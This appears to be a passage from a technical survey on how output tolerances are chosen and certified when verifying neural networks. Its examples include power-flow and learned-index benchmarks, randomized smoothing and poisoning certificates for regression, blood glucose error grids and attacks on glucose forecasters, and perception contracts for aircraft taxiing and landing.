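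Like the selection of images for the ViT benchmark, this suits a contest, but it is a circular way to set safety requirements. Suppose a line has a limit of 100 MW. An attack on one network reaches 103 MW, so its developers accept overloads of up to 4 MW. An attack on a worse network reaches 112 MW, so its developers accept overloads of up to 13 MW. Both networks might then be certified, although the same line would have to carry the extra power.

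The tolerance also has a different meaning for each requirement. A small overload heats a line gradually, so an operator may be able to accept it for a while. A prediction in which the power flowing in and out doesn't balance describes a state that can't exist. The real grid would settle into a different state, with flows that the network didn't predict and the specification didn't check. An operator would need to correct the prediction before using it, so the acceptable imbalance would depend on how well that correction works.

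A verification tool could provide more useful information if the user searched for the smallest threshold it can prove. If it proves that the overload never exceeds 8 MW, the user can try 4 MW, then 6 MW if the proof fails at 4, and so on. The result is a property of the network, and the operator can compare it with what the line can withstand.

### Database indexes and gliding drones

A learned index is a network that takes a record's key, such as a customer number, and predicts the record's position in a database. The database then searches near that position, so a limit on the error determines how far it has to look. An engineer could derive the tolerance from this use, because a larger tolerance slows the search and an error beyond the tolerance makes the search miss the record.

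The contest's NN4Sys benchmark gives pairs of intervals. For every key in one interval, the predicted position must be in the other. According to the proposers' description in Kaulen and colleagues' report, they chose the parameters, and therefore the bounds, partly to cover a variety of user needs and partly to vary the difficulty for verification tools. Learned indexes often use a first network to choose which of several others should make the final prediction. *NN4SysBench*, the proposers' presentation of the benchmark, shows a two-stage version. The tools could not handle this arrangement, or could not handle it easily, so the proposers simplified it by training one larger network instead.

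Using one output interval for many keys can also loosen the tolerance. Suppose the keys from 1,000 to 1,100 belong at positions 40 to 60, and the acceptable error is 10. The output interval has to run from 30 to 70 to include every acceptable answer. The network could then place key 1,000 at position 70, an error of 30, without violating the specification. Narrower input intervals reduce the problem but require more checks.

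Some of the proposers' requirements need no tolerance. For networks that control internet congestion, one basic property is that the sending rate must not decrease when conditions are good or increase when they are bad. Like the bearing's monotonicity requirement, this restricts only the direction of the change.

In Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, the starting point is a need without a number. They study tiny drones shaped like the winged seeds of the Javan cucumber, which could carry weather or pollution sensors. Every half second, a network shifts the drone's centre of mass to steer it along a straight downward path. Ideally, they would prove that from any starting state, the drone eventually gets within a small distance y* of the path and stays there:

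|x₆(t) + x₅(t)| ≤ y* for every time t after t*

Here x₅ is the horizontal position, x₆ is the height, and the target path is x₆ = −x₅. This is a closed-loop property because the tolerance applies to the drone's path rather than the network's output.

Kessler and colleagues mention possible harms, including collisions and drones entering unsafe airspace or landing in an endangered ecosystem. But they have no fixed unsafe region from which to calculate y*, since a drone over open fields could safely stray much further than one beside an airport.

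Kessler and colleagues couldn't prove the ideal property because the verification tool Marabou can't handle the equations of flight, and another tool, CORA, can't handle unlimited time. They replaced it with simpler properties, including a limit on how quickly the network's output changes with its input, which leaves out the flight dynamics. Even with simplified equations, CORA's estimate of where the drone could go tended to grow exponentially after relatively few steps unless they divided the starting states into small groups. The goal of staying near the path came from the application, but the tools determined which requirements the team could check. They describe the results as limited in scope and usefulness.

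Relating an acceptable output error to an acceptable path error requires a calculation based on the system's dynamics. That calculation is more practical for an aircraft on a taxiway than for a fluttering seed.

### Proving a tolerance with random noise

Whoever chooses the tolerance, a tool still has to prove that the model meets it. For large models, one option is randomized smoothing, which the cost-sensitive certificates for photographs used. In a regressor, it replaces each prediction with an average over many noisy copies of the input. If f is the original network and e is random noise of strength σ, the smoothed model is

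g(x) = the average of f(x + e).

*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) reviews two recent methods of this kind, α-smoothing and RS-Reg. The user chooses a region of acceptable outputs, and the method estimates the probability that the original network's outputs fall inside it when noise is added. A high enough probability gives a certified radius, as it does for a classifier. The outputs don't need to follow any particular distribution.

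Zhang and Frank object that this throws away information. Suppose the region runs from 95 to 105. A network whose noisy outputs all lie between 99.9 and 100.1 has the same probability of staying inside the region, 100%, as one whose outputs are spread across it. The first network is much steadier, but counting only the outputs inside the region doesn't capture that, so the certified radius is often smaller than necessary.

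Zhang and Frank also object that the tolerance is usually measured from the wrong model's output. The methods certify that the smoothed output stays close to the original network's output f(x), but the user receives the smoothed prediction g(x). If the original network predicts 50, the smoothed model predicts 47, and the tolerance is 4, the certificate allows outputs from 46 to 54. A perturbation could therefore move the user's prediction from 47 to 54, a change of 7. They note that people can centre the region on g(x) in practice, but then the methods' proofs no longer apply.

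Their own certificate limits the change in g directly. Let C be the variance of the original network's outputs under noise, which is the square of their standard deviation, and let ε be the tolerance. (Elsewhere ε is the size of the input change.) The simplest version gives the radius

R = σ · √(ln(1 + ε²/C))

If σ is 0.5 and the outputs have a standard deviation of 5, a tolerance of 5 gives a radius of 0.42. A tolerance of 10 raises the radius to 0.63, and a tolerance of 2.5 lowers it to 0.24. For a given σ, the radius depends only on the ratio of the tolerance to the standard deviation, so halving the standard deviation has the same effect as doubling the tolerance.

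A more detailed version also uses the steepness of g at the input, written G. The largest possible change within a distance R is then

√(C − σ²G²) · √(e^(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²) + R · G

The user looks for the largest R at which this is no more than ε. In the example with a tolerance of 5, a steepness of zero increases the radius from 0.42 to 0.54. Zhang and Frank tested their method on a network that estimates the rotation of a handwritten digit, and including the steepness gave significantly larger radii than α-smoothing. As with smoothed classifiers, the certificate holds only with high probability, because C and G are estimates from a sample.

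### Tolerances and poisoned training data

An attacker can also change a prediction by tampering with the training data, which is called poisoning. The allowed changes then apply to the training set, but the condition on the output can stay the same. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, require a prediction to stay between two bounds, which they describe as "user-specified and application dependent".

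In one method, the user splits the training data into separate parts, trains a small model on each and takes the median of their predictions. Each prediction counts as a yes vote if it is at or below a threshold. The median is at or below the threshold exactly when a majority of the votes are yes. Proving that the median stays at or below the threshold is therefore the same problem as proving that a two-label classifier keeps its majority.

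For example, suppose five models predict 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The median is 4, and at least three models have to stay at or below the threshold.

| Upper threshold | Models at or below it | Models an attacker can corrupt without breaking the bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5.4 | 4 | 1 |
| 6.4 | 5 | 2 |

Adding or deleting one training example affects only one of the five models, so with a threshold of 5.4 the prediction is safe against any one such change. Raising the threshold above 6.4 gives no further protection, because an attacker who controls three of the five models can always move the median. If the user also sets a lower bound, the certified number of changes is the smaller of the numbers for the two bounds.

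Like α-smoothing, this method records only whether each output is inside or outside the limit. Losing the exact values matters less here because the method assumes that an attacker who changes one training example can make the affected model predict anything, whether it originally predicted 2 or 5.

The assumption is often too pessimistic, so Hammoudeh and Lowd also calculate how many changes each model can withstand. Suppose an attacker needs at least 3, 4, 5 and 6 changes to push the first, second, third and fourth models over the threshold of 5.4. Moving the median over the threshold requires corrupting two of them, which takes at least 3 + 4 = 7 changes, so the prediction is safe against any 6 changes. In their experiments, they could guarantee up to half of the test predictions when an attacker changed 1% of the training set, and up to 30% when the attacker changed 4%. These shares depend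 on the bounds as well as the models, since wider bounds are easier to guarantee.

Blum and Nguyen (2026), in *Robustly Reliable Learning for Regression*, calculate exactly which predictions are possible if an attacker has corrupted up to a given number of training examples, without requiring a tolerance in advance. The user must supply that number and a limit on how fast the true function can change, and the uncorrupted data must fit the function exactly.

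In their example, three training points have the values 10, −10 and 0, at most one of them is corrupt, and the function can change by no more than 1 per unit of distance. The new input is 1 unit from each of the first two points and 10 from the third. The first two can't both be genuine, because they are at most 2 units apart and their values differ by 20. The prediction must be between 9 and 10 if the first is genuine, or between −10 and −9 if the second is.

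The possible predictions therefore form two separate intervals. A tolerance of 10 around zero would accept both intervals and every value between them. That includes zero, which no function consistent with two of the three points can predict.

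## Blood glucose readings: zones of clinical harm

People with diabetes measure their blood glucose to decide whether to eat sugar, take insulin or do nothing. Insulin lowers glucose, and an overdose causes hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose), which can lead to unconsciousness or death. A wrong reading therefore does harm mainly through the treatment it leads to. Since 1987, diabetes researchers have used charts called error grids to grade errors by that treatment. A grid has true glucose on one axis and the measured value on the other, and its zones show how dangerous each combination is.

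Two kinds of device produce the readings. A meter tests a drop of blood, usually from a fingertip. A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) uses a sensor under the skin to give a new estimate every few minutes. Values below are in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) unless they are percentages.

### The Clarke grid

William Clarke and four colleagues introduced the first grid in *Evaluating clinical accuracy of systems for self-monitoring of blood glucose* (1987). They based its borders on their own assumptions about treatment, not on a survey of other clinicians. They assumed that patients aim for a level between 70 and 180 and try to correct any reading outside that range, and that leaving a true level below 70 or above 240 untreated is a mistake.

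| Zone | Error | Likely result | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | the reading is within 20% of the true value, or both are below 70 | correct treatment | 100 read as 115 |
| B | more than 20% off, but not in zones C to E | harmless treatment or none | 100 read as 150 |
| C | an acceptable level looks much too high or too low | unnecessary treatment | 100 read as 220 |
| D | a level that needs treatment looks acceptable | no treatment | 50 read as 100 |
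| E | a low level looks high, or a high level looks low | the opposite of the right treatment | 50 read as 200 |

*Noninvasive Glucose Sensing In Vivo*, a review of newer sensors, describes zone B as still clinically acceptable, and many studies combine zones A and B into one percentage. If both zones count as safe, the safe outputs for any given true value form an interval. The next table compares this interval with the tolerance in ISO 15197:2013, the international standard for home meters. That tolerance is 15 mg/dL for true values below 100 mg/dL and 15% above that.

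| True value | ISO tolerance | Clarke zone A | Clarke zones A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 45 to 75 | up to 72 | up to 72 |
| 100 | 85 to 115 | 80 to 120 | below 210 |
| 300 | 255 to 345 | 240 to 360 | above 180 |

The interval is lopsided, as it was for the engine-life score, but here the stricter side depends on the true value. When true glucose is 60, an underestimate does no harm because the patient should eat sugar anyway. When it is 300, an overestimate is usually tolerable because the patient needs insulin anyway, although too large an overestimate could lead to an overdose.

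The borders can be abrupt. A true 60 read as 72 is in zone A, but read as 73 it is in zone D, with no zone B between. The borders are also easy to misapply. Torimoto and Okada (2026), in *Trends in accuracy management of continuous glucose monitoring systems*, place a true 310 read as 400 in zone A, but the error is 29%, so it belongs in zone B.

### Asking clinicians

In *A new consensus error grid to evaluate the clinical significance of inaccuracies*, Parkes, Slatin and colleagues (2000) asked 100 diabetes experts to assign errors to five risk categories. The experts' judgement replaced that of five people.

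Each expert in the survey first divided the glucose scale into five ranges according to what a patient should do: get emergency treatment for low glucose, take sugar, do nothing, take insulin, or get emergency treatment for high glucose. The expert then filled in a five-by-five form, rating the risk to a patient whose true level was in one range but who took the action for another. The five correct combinations were already marked "no risk", which left 20 to rate.

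This is a cost matrix whose labels are treatments. Once each reading has an assigned treatment, the harm of a numerical error depends on which treatment the patient gets and which one they needed. The experts therefore had to judge only 20 mistakes instead of every possible pair of readings.

Parkes and colleagues produced separate grids for type 1 and type 2 diabetes. *The Progress of Glucose Monitoring* explains that they did this because people with type 2 can tolerate larger errors. Most users eventually dropped the type 2 grid. Each grid has a single sharp line between neighbouring zones, which doesn't show how widely the experts' answers varied.

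The surveillance error grid, which Klonoff, Lias and colleagues published in 2014, keeps more of that information. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had requested it to help judge how dangerous a recalled meter was. This time 206 clinicians took part, and each considered two of four kinds of patient. Profil, a company that runs diabetes trials, lists them:

- type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump
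- type 1 with a CGM and several injections a day
- type 2 with insulin injections
- type 2 without insulin

*Computing the Surveillance Error Grid Analysis* (Kovatchev, Wakeman and Breton, 2014) describes how the clinicians, as in the earlier survey, set ranges for five actions and rated the risk of taking the wrong one, now from 0 (none) to 4 (extreme). The developers then averaged the risk across all 412 responses for every pair of whole-number glucose values from 20 to 600, which gave 337,561 ratings.

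Klonoff and colleagues found consistent boundaries across the four kinds of patient. They found no significant differences between clinicians who treat adults and those who treat children, or among four types of clinician. Answers from inside and outside the United States differed slightly, but the panel did not think the difference justified separate grids.

Individual clinicians agreed less. Each clinician's chart has sharp steps between risk levels, but Kovatchev and colleagues note that the lines in the combined chart are blurred and the risk rises almost continuously, because clinicians put the steps in different places. Averaging also hides how much they disagreed. A score of 1 could mean that everyone considered an error slightly risky, or that three quarters saw no risk and a quarter saw extreme risk. Someone defining a safe output set would probably want to treat those two cases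 differently.

The newest general grid comes from the Diabetes Technology Society, which convened 89 experts for *The Diabetes Technology Society Error Grid and Trend Accuracy Matrix* (2024). They started from the surveillance grid, straightened its borders and defined five zones that apply equally to meters and CGMs. When they applied the new grid to data from 18 meters, only 2.6% of the readings moved from zone A to zone B and 2.6% from B to A, according to Healio's *New error grid better tailored to assess CGM accuracy* (2025).

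None of these grids suits every patient. *The hypoglycaemia error grid* describes a separate survey of British specialists in congenital hyperinsulinism, a condition in which children produce too much insulin. Low glucose is the main danger for these children, so the grid uses a lower limit of 63 and covers only levels up to about 180. Hospitals also measure glucose in newborns, but *Evaluation of commercial point-of-care glucometers for detection and monitoring of neonatal hypoglycemia* notes that no grid exists for newborns in general.

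### Fixed tolerances for meters and monitors

ISO 15197:2013 requires at least 95% of a meter's readings to fall within the standard's tolerance. The standard also requires 99% of readings to fall in zones A and B of the type 1 Parkes grid, according to Medaval's *Clinical Accuracy of Blood Glucose Meters*.

Kovatchev and colleagues simulated 3,334 readings from a meter with exactly 5% of its readings outside the ISO tolerance, to see how many tolerated errors carry a risk. On the surveillance grid, 3.2% of the readings carried some risk. So at least a third of the readings outside the tolerance were harmless by the clinicians' average rating. In another simulation, every reading met the tolerance, but five, all overestimates, still carried a slight risk.

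The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) gives the US requirements for CGMs that send readings to other devices, such as insulin pumps. A manufacturer has to show the following in a clinical study, with 95% confidence for each percentage.

| Monitor's reading | Narrow limit | Wide limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| below 70 | more than 85% within 15 mg/dL | more than 98% within 40 mg/dL |
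| 70 to 180 | more than 70% within 15% | more than 99% within 40% |
| above 180 | more than 80% within 15% | more than 99% within 40% |

Over the whole range, more than 87% of readings must also be within 20% of the true value. No reading below 70 in the study may correspond to a true level above 180, and no reading above 180 may correspond to a true level below 70. These are the errors in Clarke's zone E. The FDA thus allows some moderate errors but none that would lead to the opposite treatment. A certificate for a neural network covers every allowed input, so it has no direct equivalent of "85% of readings", but it could express the two prohibitions.

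Two readings show how much the verdict depends on the rule.

| Rule | True 60 read as 75 | True 300 read as 245 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO tolerance | within (15 mg/dL too high) | outside (18% too low) |
| Clarke grid | zone D | zone A |
| Parkes grid, type 1 | zone A | zone A |
| FDA's narrow limit | outside (25% too high) | outside |
| FDA's wide limit | within | within |

The first reading is just inside the ISO tolerance, but a patient with low glucose who relied on it would think nothing was wrong. The Clarke grid counts this as a missed low, because anything below 70 needs treatment and 75 doesn't. The second reading is outside the ISO tolerance, but the patient needs insulin at both the true and the measured level. The dose might be slightly too small, but Clarke and colleagues counted an error of that size as harmless.

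The ISO tolerance is not necessarily dangerous at low glucose. For a true value of 60, zone A of the Parkes grid extends up to about 83, so the 100 experts' consensus also accepts a reading of 75. The newest grid's border between zones A and B is very similar to the Parkes grid's. The disagreement is over whether every level below 70 needs immediate treatment. The FDA's limit differs for another reason, because the FDA chooses the band by the monitor's reading. A reading of 75 gets a percentage limit, which allows an error of only 9 when the true value is 60.

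The accuracy manufacturers can achieve also influences these tolerances. In 1987 the American Diabetes Association set an accuracy goal based on clinical need, but meters couldn't reach it. Three decades later, Klonoff and colleagues arranged tests of 18 meters sold in the United States, using limits very similar to ISO's, and only six passed all three trials.

### What counts as a successful attack

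A glucose predictor is a model that forecasts a patient's glucose from recent readings and other data, such as meals, insulin doses and heart rate. Researchers who attack these models have to decide which wrong forecasts count as unsafe.

*Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (2024) describes an attacker who pushes glucose forecasts into the high range so that an app misdiagnoses a patient as having high glucose. It reports the damage as root mean square error, a measure of average error size that gives extra weight to large errors and ignores their direction.

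The attack in *Learning from the Good Ones* (2025) has a similar goal, but the forecast must be high when the patient's glucose is actually low or normal. The attacker intercepts the Bluetooth signal from a CGM and replaces its readings. "High" means above 125 when fasting and above 180 after a meal, and the false readings can be anything from that threshold to 499. A reading of 60 could become 300, a much larger change than the faint perturbations in image tests.

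Some made-up forecasts for a patient who hasn't eaten show what each measure picks up.

| True glucose | Forecast under attack | False "high" | Clarke zone | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 | 130 | yes | A | 100 |
| 60 | 120 | no | D | 3,600 |
| 60 | 200 | yes | E | 19,600 |
| 250 | 100 | no | D | 22,500 |

The threshold rule counts the first forecast as a success for the attacker, though an error of 10 is unlikely to change anyone's treatment. It does not count the second, which hides a dangerous low. Squared error ranks the fourth forecast as the worst, but the third is more urgent because it could lead somebody with low glucose to take insulin. A model might therefore look robust to false highs and still miss lows. A defence that halves the average error might also leave the most dangerous forecasts unchanged.

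The threshold rule fits the attacker's goal in these studies, which is to make the patient take insulin unnecessarily. It would be a poor specification for also protecting against sensor faults, since a fault can push a forecast in either direction.

*ROAST* (2026) considers misleading alerts and treatment recommendations as well as misleading forecasts. Its attacker tries to cause them by altering glucose readings, while keeping the readings physiologically plausible to avoid detection. An app might recommend an unnecessary dose even if safety interlocks prevent the attacker from operating the pump directly. If the recommended dose is the output that matters, a small change in the forecast that crosses a treatment threshold may do more harm than a large one that leaves the dose the same.

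The choice of measure also matters for ordinary noise. *Accuracy of continuous glucose monitoring during noncardiac surgery* reports an average error of 15.3%, with about 95% of readings between 46% below and 35% above the true value. This is poor against a 15% tolerance. Yet more than 98% of the readings at each stage carried no more than moderate risk on the newest grid, and more than 99.2% fell in acceptable zones on the Clarke and Parkes grids. The 98% figure is generous because it includes moderate-risk errors, which can still lead to the wrong treatment.

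A high share of estimates in the safe zones can also hide where a model fails. *Uncertainty-aware fourier-encoded attentive Bi-GRU for non-invasive blood glucose estimation* presents a network that estimates glucose from light passed through the skin and from the skin's electrical conductance. In testing, 99.1% of its estimates fell in Clarke zones A and B, and the other 0.9% all fell in zone D, at the very low and very high glucose levels that were rare in the data. If only 2% of a patient's readings were truly low or high, an error rate of 0.9% could mean missing almost half of them. The test also split the data by sample, and the network has not been evaluated on the Clarke grid with people it wasn't trained on.

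### Trends and automated insulin

All four general grids grade one reading at a time, on the assumption that somebody will act on it. Kovatchev and colleagues note that even a very inaccurate reading doesn't always lead to the wrong treatment, because patients also consider their experience and circumstances. For example, a patient who feels shaky may eat sugar regardless of what the meter shows.

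An automated insulin delivery system uses CGM readings to forecast glucose levels and adjust a pump, often without the patient's confirmation. Torimoto and Okada warn that in such systems an error of only 15 to 20 mg/dL can lead to too much insulin or a missed episode of low glucose.

Errors that are harmless one at a time can add up if they are all in the same direction. Suppose a CGM always reads 19% too high. Every reading would be in Clarke zone A, but a pump set to stop insulin when the reading falls to 70 mg/dL would keep delivering it until the true level was about 59 mg/dL. Conversely, a single very inaccurate reading may do little harm if the pump gives insulin in small amounts and the next reading is correct.

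Errors in the direction of glucose change can cause harm even when each reading is close to the true level. Suppose glucose falls from 100 to 88 mg/dL in five minutes, while the CGM reads 90 and then 100. Both readings are within the ISO tolerance and in Clarke zone A, but together they show glucose rising by 2 mg/dL per minute when it is falling by 2.4. A pump that acts on the trend might add insulin just as the patient needs less.

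For this case, the FDA requires that no more than 1% of a CGM's measurements show glucose rising faster than 1 mg/dL per minute when it is falling faster than 2 mg/dL per minute. The same limit applies to the reverse error, a measured fall during a true rise. A user could write a similar requirement for a glucose predictor in VNN-LIB 2.0, using one copy of the network for each moment, as for the stop-sign detector.

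Researchers have also extended the grids to trends with the continuous glucose error grid, which scores the glucose level and its rate of change separately. *Point and trend accuracy of continuous glucose monitoring using intravenous microdialysis* applied it to 354 pairs of measurements from seven critically ill patients. For the level, 91% of the pairs were in zone A and 9% in zone B. For the rate, 96% were in zone A, 3.7% in zone B and 0.3% in zone C. The two scores can differ because a sensor that always reads too high by the same amount can still track every rise and fall.

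The newest grid comes with a Trend Accuracy Matrix, which has five categories of risk for the difference between the reported trend and the true one. Healio's account shows that the scale is deliberately uneven:

| Error in the reported trend | Risk |
| --- | --- |
| slightly too low | mild |
| slightly too high | moderate |
| rise greatly underestimated | high |
| rise greatly overestimated | extreme |

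Exaggerating a rise in blood glucose is worse than understating it by a similar amount, presumably because exaggeration encourages an insulin overdose. In a combined set of continuous glucose monitor (CGM) data, 73% of the reported trends matched the true category, and none was an extreme error in either direction.

A trend score still only compares readings with the true values. Predicting what happens to the patient after the pump acts takes a closed-loop analysis, with a model of how insulin and food affect glucose. *GlucOS* (2024), a design for a secure insulin delivery system, defines its main security goal as reducing or eliminating low glucose caused by an attack. It allows for a malicious predictive model that can request any dose of insulin, so no limit on forecast error could make the patient safe. It also considers an attacker who never touches the electronics but serves the patient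 meals with carefully chosen amounts of carbohydrate, which changes the readings and therefore the doses.

*GlucOS* assumes that the continuous glucose monitor has not been attacked. If the readings are false, a system can keep the measured glucose within safe limits while the patient's real glucose falls, so someone still has to decide which sensor errors are acceptable.

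## Aircraft taxiing and landing: deriving the tolerance from the whole system

Engineers can sometimes calculate which sensor errors are acceptable. To do so, they need a safety goal for the whole system, a model of how the system moves, and the rule its controller follows. All three are available for a taxiing aircraft, whose motion is much easier to describe with a few equations than a patient's health is.

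The usual example is TaxiNet, a neural network from Boeing that takes a camera image of the taxiway and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line, in metres, and the angle at which it is pointing, in degrees. A controller steers according to these estimates, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes another picture. The aircraft must not leave the pavement, which is a property of this whole closed loop. The requirement on the network is derived from that property, so a network that meets it keeps the aircraft on the pavement, provided the model of the system is right. The handwritten properties of ACAS Xu, by contrast, did not rule out collisions.

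### A one-dimensional example

Suppose an aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centre line, and ignore its heading. Let x be its true offset, positive to the right, and let e be the error of the estimate, so the network outputs x + e. At each step the controller moves the aircraft back by half the estimated offset. The next offset is

x − (x + e)/2 = (x − e)/2

This lies between −10 and 10 exactly when

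x − 20 ≤ e ≤ x + 20.

| True offset | Tolerated error | Tolerated estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −10 | −30 to 10 | −40 to 0 |
| 0 | −20 to 20 | −20 to 20 |
| 5 | −15 to 25 | −10 to 30 |
| 10 | −10 to 30 | 0 to 40 |

At the right-hand edge, the network can safely overestimate the offset by up to 30 metres but underestimate it by only 10. An estimate of −1 there would make the controller steer further right and off the pavement. An estimate above 40 would send the aircraft across the centre line and off the other side.

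Checking a single step is enough, because if every offset from −10 to 10 leads to another offset in that range, the aircraft never leaves it. The tolerated range of estimates is also as wide as possible, because any estimate outside it takes the aircraft off the pavement at the next step.

An engineer who wants one symmetric tolerance for every offset, like the fixed tolerances of the remaining-life estimators, has to use the tightest limit in the table, which is 10 metres. This is safe but rejects many harmless errors, because the range of safe errors is 40 metres wide at every offset and the fixed tolerance covers only 20 metres of it. At x = 10, an error of 25 metres moves the aircraft to x = −7.5, which is safe but counts as a violation under the fixed tolerance.

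The tolerance also depends on the controller. If the controller corrected by 1.5 times the estimated offset instead of 0.5 times, an aircraft at x = 10 could tolerate only errors from −10 to about 3.3, so the symmetric tolerance would shrink to about 3.3.

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, did a fuller version of this calculation, with both offset and heading. Their aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and fails if it is 10 metres or more from the centre line. They collected a network's errors on simulated runway images and set symmetric bounds wide enough to include a chosen share of those errors. They then calculated the worst outcome that errors within those bounds could cause in 20 seconds.

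An aircraft that starts on the centre line is safe with bounds that cover up to 99.68% of the observed errors. With bounds that cover 99.7%, the controller can fail with its original settings, but some other settings are still safe. A controller that reacts too strongly to the estimated offset overcorrects, as in the example. One that reacts too strongly to the estimated heading can let the aircraft drift off course while the aircraft appears to be aligned. If a network isn't accurate enough, an engineer can therefore sometimes adjust the controller instead of retraining the network.

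### Perception contracts

A perception contract is a general version of the table above. It is a map M that gives, for each true state x of the system, the set M(x) of outputs allowed there. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require two things of it:

- **Conformance:** in every state and environment covered, the network's actual output lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** the system stays safe even if each output can be any value in M(x).

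M(x) is a safe output set that depends on the aircraft's true position, not on the network's prediction for an original image. In the one-dimensional example, the widest correct contract allows estimates from 2x − 20 to 2x + 20. If the network's errors never exceed 3 metres, the interval from x − 3 to x + 3 is also a contract. The interval from x − 2 to x + 2 might not be, because the network's estimate could fall outside it.

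The proof that a contract guarantees safety compares the real aircraft with an imaginary one, whose network may output anything in M(x).

1. Both aircraft start from the same set of states.
2. Suppose that at some moment the real aircraft is in a state that the imaginary one could also reach. By conformance, the real network's output is in M(x).
3. The imaginary aircraft could have received the same output, so it could also reach the real aircraft's next state.
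4. The real aircraft therefore never reaches a state that the imaginary one could not. By correctness, all of those states are safe.

This lets engineers split the work. They can check correctness from the equations for the aircraft and its controller, without any images, and check conformance by comparing single outputs with the true state, without simulating a flight. Conformance has to hold in every state the real aircraft will visit. Li and colleagues point out that a very rough overestimate of these states is enough, which avoids the apparent circularity of having to know them in advance.

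*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) lists contracts as one of three approaches. The other two are modelling the camera so that tools can analyse the network directly, and replacing both the camera and the network with a table of probabilities.

### Landing by camera

Li and colleagues applied the method to a prototype that lands an aircraft using a camera. A network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation converts them into the aircraft's position and angles. The aircraft descends along a 3-degree slope from about 2.3 kilometres away and must abandon the approach if it leaves a series of boxes that shrink towards the touchdown point. The simulated flights ran the prototype's own perception code.

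The environment consists of two numbers, the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun. The search for a contract has four steps.

1. Sample positions and lighting conditions, run the perception software on them, and fit a set M(x) that contains a chosen share of the outputs.
2. Calculate everywhere the aircraft could go if each output can be any value in M(x).
3. If some of those paths leave the boxes, divide the starting positions into smaller groups, drop the lighting conditions in which the estimates are far from the truth, and start again.
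4. Stop when every path stays inside the boxes, or when all the paths from some group are outside them at the same moment, which is a counterexample.

The network's own errors therefore set the size of the tolerated error, and the safety goal determines in which lighting those errors are small enough. In the one-dimensional example, the safety goal set the size directly.

Li and colleagues wanted at least 90% of outputs to conform, with 99.9% confidence. By a standard inequality, the true share in n random samples is at most √(ln(1/δ)/2n) below the measured share, with probability 1 − δ. A gap of one percentage point at δ = 0.001 requires about 34,500 samples. Li and colleagues used 40,000, and 92.4% of the outputs conformed after 12 rounds of refinement.

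| Simulated landings | Number | Left the boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| in lighting that the contract covers | 30 | 0 |
| in lighting that the search dropped | 10 | 8 |
| from a counterexample found with a wider range of starting positions | 30 | 30 |

The search also found a failure that an engineer might not have guessed. At one range of sun angles, the system failed in nearly normal ambient light because glare hid the runway points. At the same angles in dimmer light, it worked because the sun made up for the missing brightness.

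However, the proof requires every output to conform to the contract, and 92.4% falls well short of that. In the 30 landings, 98.6% of roughly 30,000 outputs conformed, so about 14 per landing did not, and the proof doesn't apply to a typical landing. All 30 landings ended safely, although one strayed outside the region that the calculation had allowed. With no failures in 30 landings, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

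A second test, with a drone flying through gates, had a target of only 70% conformance. All 20 simulated flights in the covered conditions were safe, and 19 of 20 in other conditions were unsafe. The method was clearly good at finding the conditions in which the perception software works, but 70% conformance is a weak basis for calling the result a proof.

### Weakest assumptions about the network

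In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) compute the weakest assumption about the network's outputs that guarantees safety. They derive it from a model of the controller and the aircraft, without using the network itself. A network keeps the aircraft safe if and only if it satisfies this assumption.

The method needs a model with a finite number of states. For TaxiNet, the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and keep its heading within 35 degrees of it. The coarsest model divides the offset into three zones (left, centre and right) and the heading into three (turned left, straight and turned right), so the network has nine possible outputs. The controller responds to each with a command to go straight, turn left or turn right. The algorithm starts from the unsafe states and works backwards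 to find the outputs that could lead to them.

The table shows what this gives for each true state on the right-hand side. The left-hand side is a mirror image.

| True state | Safe commands | Acceptable outputs out of 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| centre, straight | any | 9 |
| centre, turned right | straight or left | 6 |
| right, straight | straight or left | 6 |
| right, turned right | left | 3 |

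A rule that required the correct output would accept only one of the nine outputs in each row. In the last row, the specification also accepts "centre, turned right" and "right, straight", because the controller turns left in response to all three. The specification groups outputs by the command they lead to, much as the glucose grids group readings by treatment.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also list how often a version of TaxiNet makes each error, so we can estimate how much the grouping matters. The frequencies come from 11,108 test images, and *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains how to derive them. When the aircraft is in the right-hand zone, the network outputs "right" 60.2% of the time and "centre" otherwise. When the aircraft is turned right, the network outputs the correct heading 51.6% of the time. Under the model's assumption that errors in offset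 and heading are independent, the results for the two most dangerous states are as follows.

| True state | Output correct | Output acceptable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| left, turned left | 31% | 97% |
| right, turned right | 31% | 74% |

The network is equally inaccurate on both sides, but its outputs are unsafe far more often on the right, where about a quarter of them would lead to an unsafe state at the next step. The model of the aircraft's movement probably exaggerates this danger because its steps are very large, with a single turn from the centre moving the aircraft into the next zone. The difference between the two sides would still be a good reason to collect more training images from the right.

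The calculation is feasible for finer models. A model with 101 offset zones, and therefore 303 possible outputs, took 82 seconds on a laptop. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner is using the resulting specifications to help work out requirements for the network.

They also compute a version of the assumption that refers only to the sequence of outputs. A monitor can check this version during use, without knowing the aircraft's true position, and halt the system when the sequence breaks the assumption. This guarantees safety within the model, but the probability of a halt approaches 100% the longer the system runs, though it rises more slowly if the network is more accurate. The monitor has to halt the system for any sequence that could be dangerous from some position, even if the aircraft is somewhere else. Frequent halts are a nuisance during taxiing, and a landing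 aircraft can't stop in the air.

### Giving each error a risk

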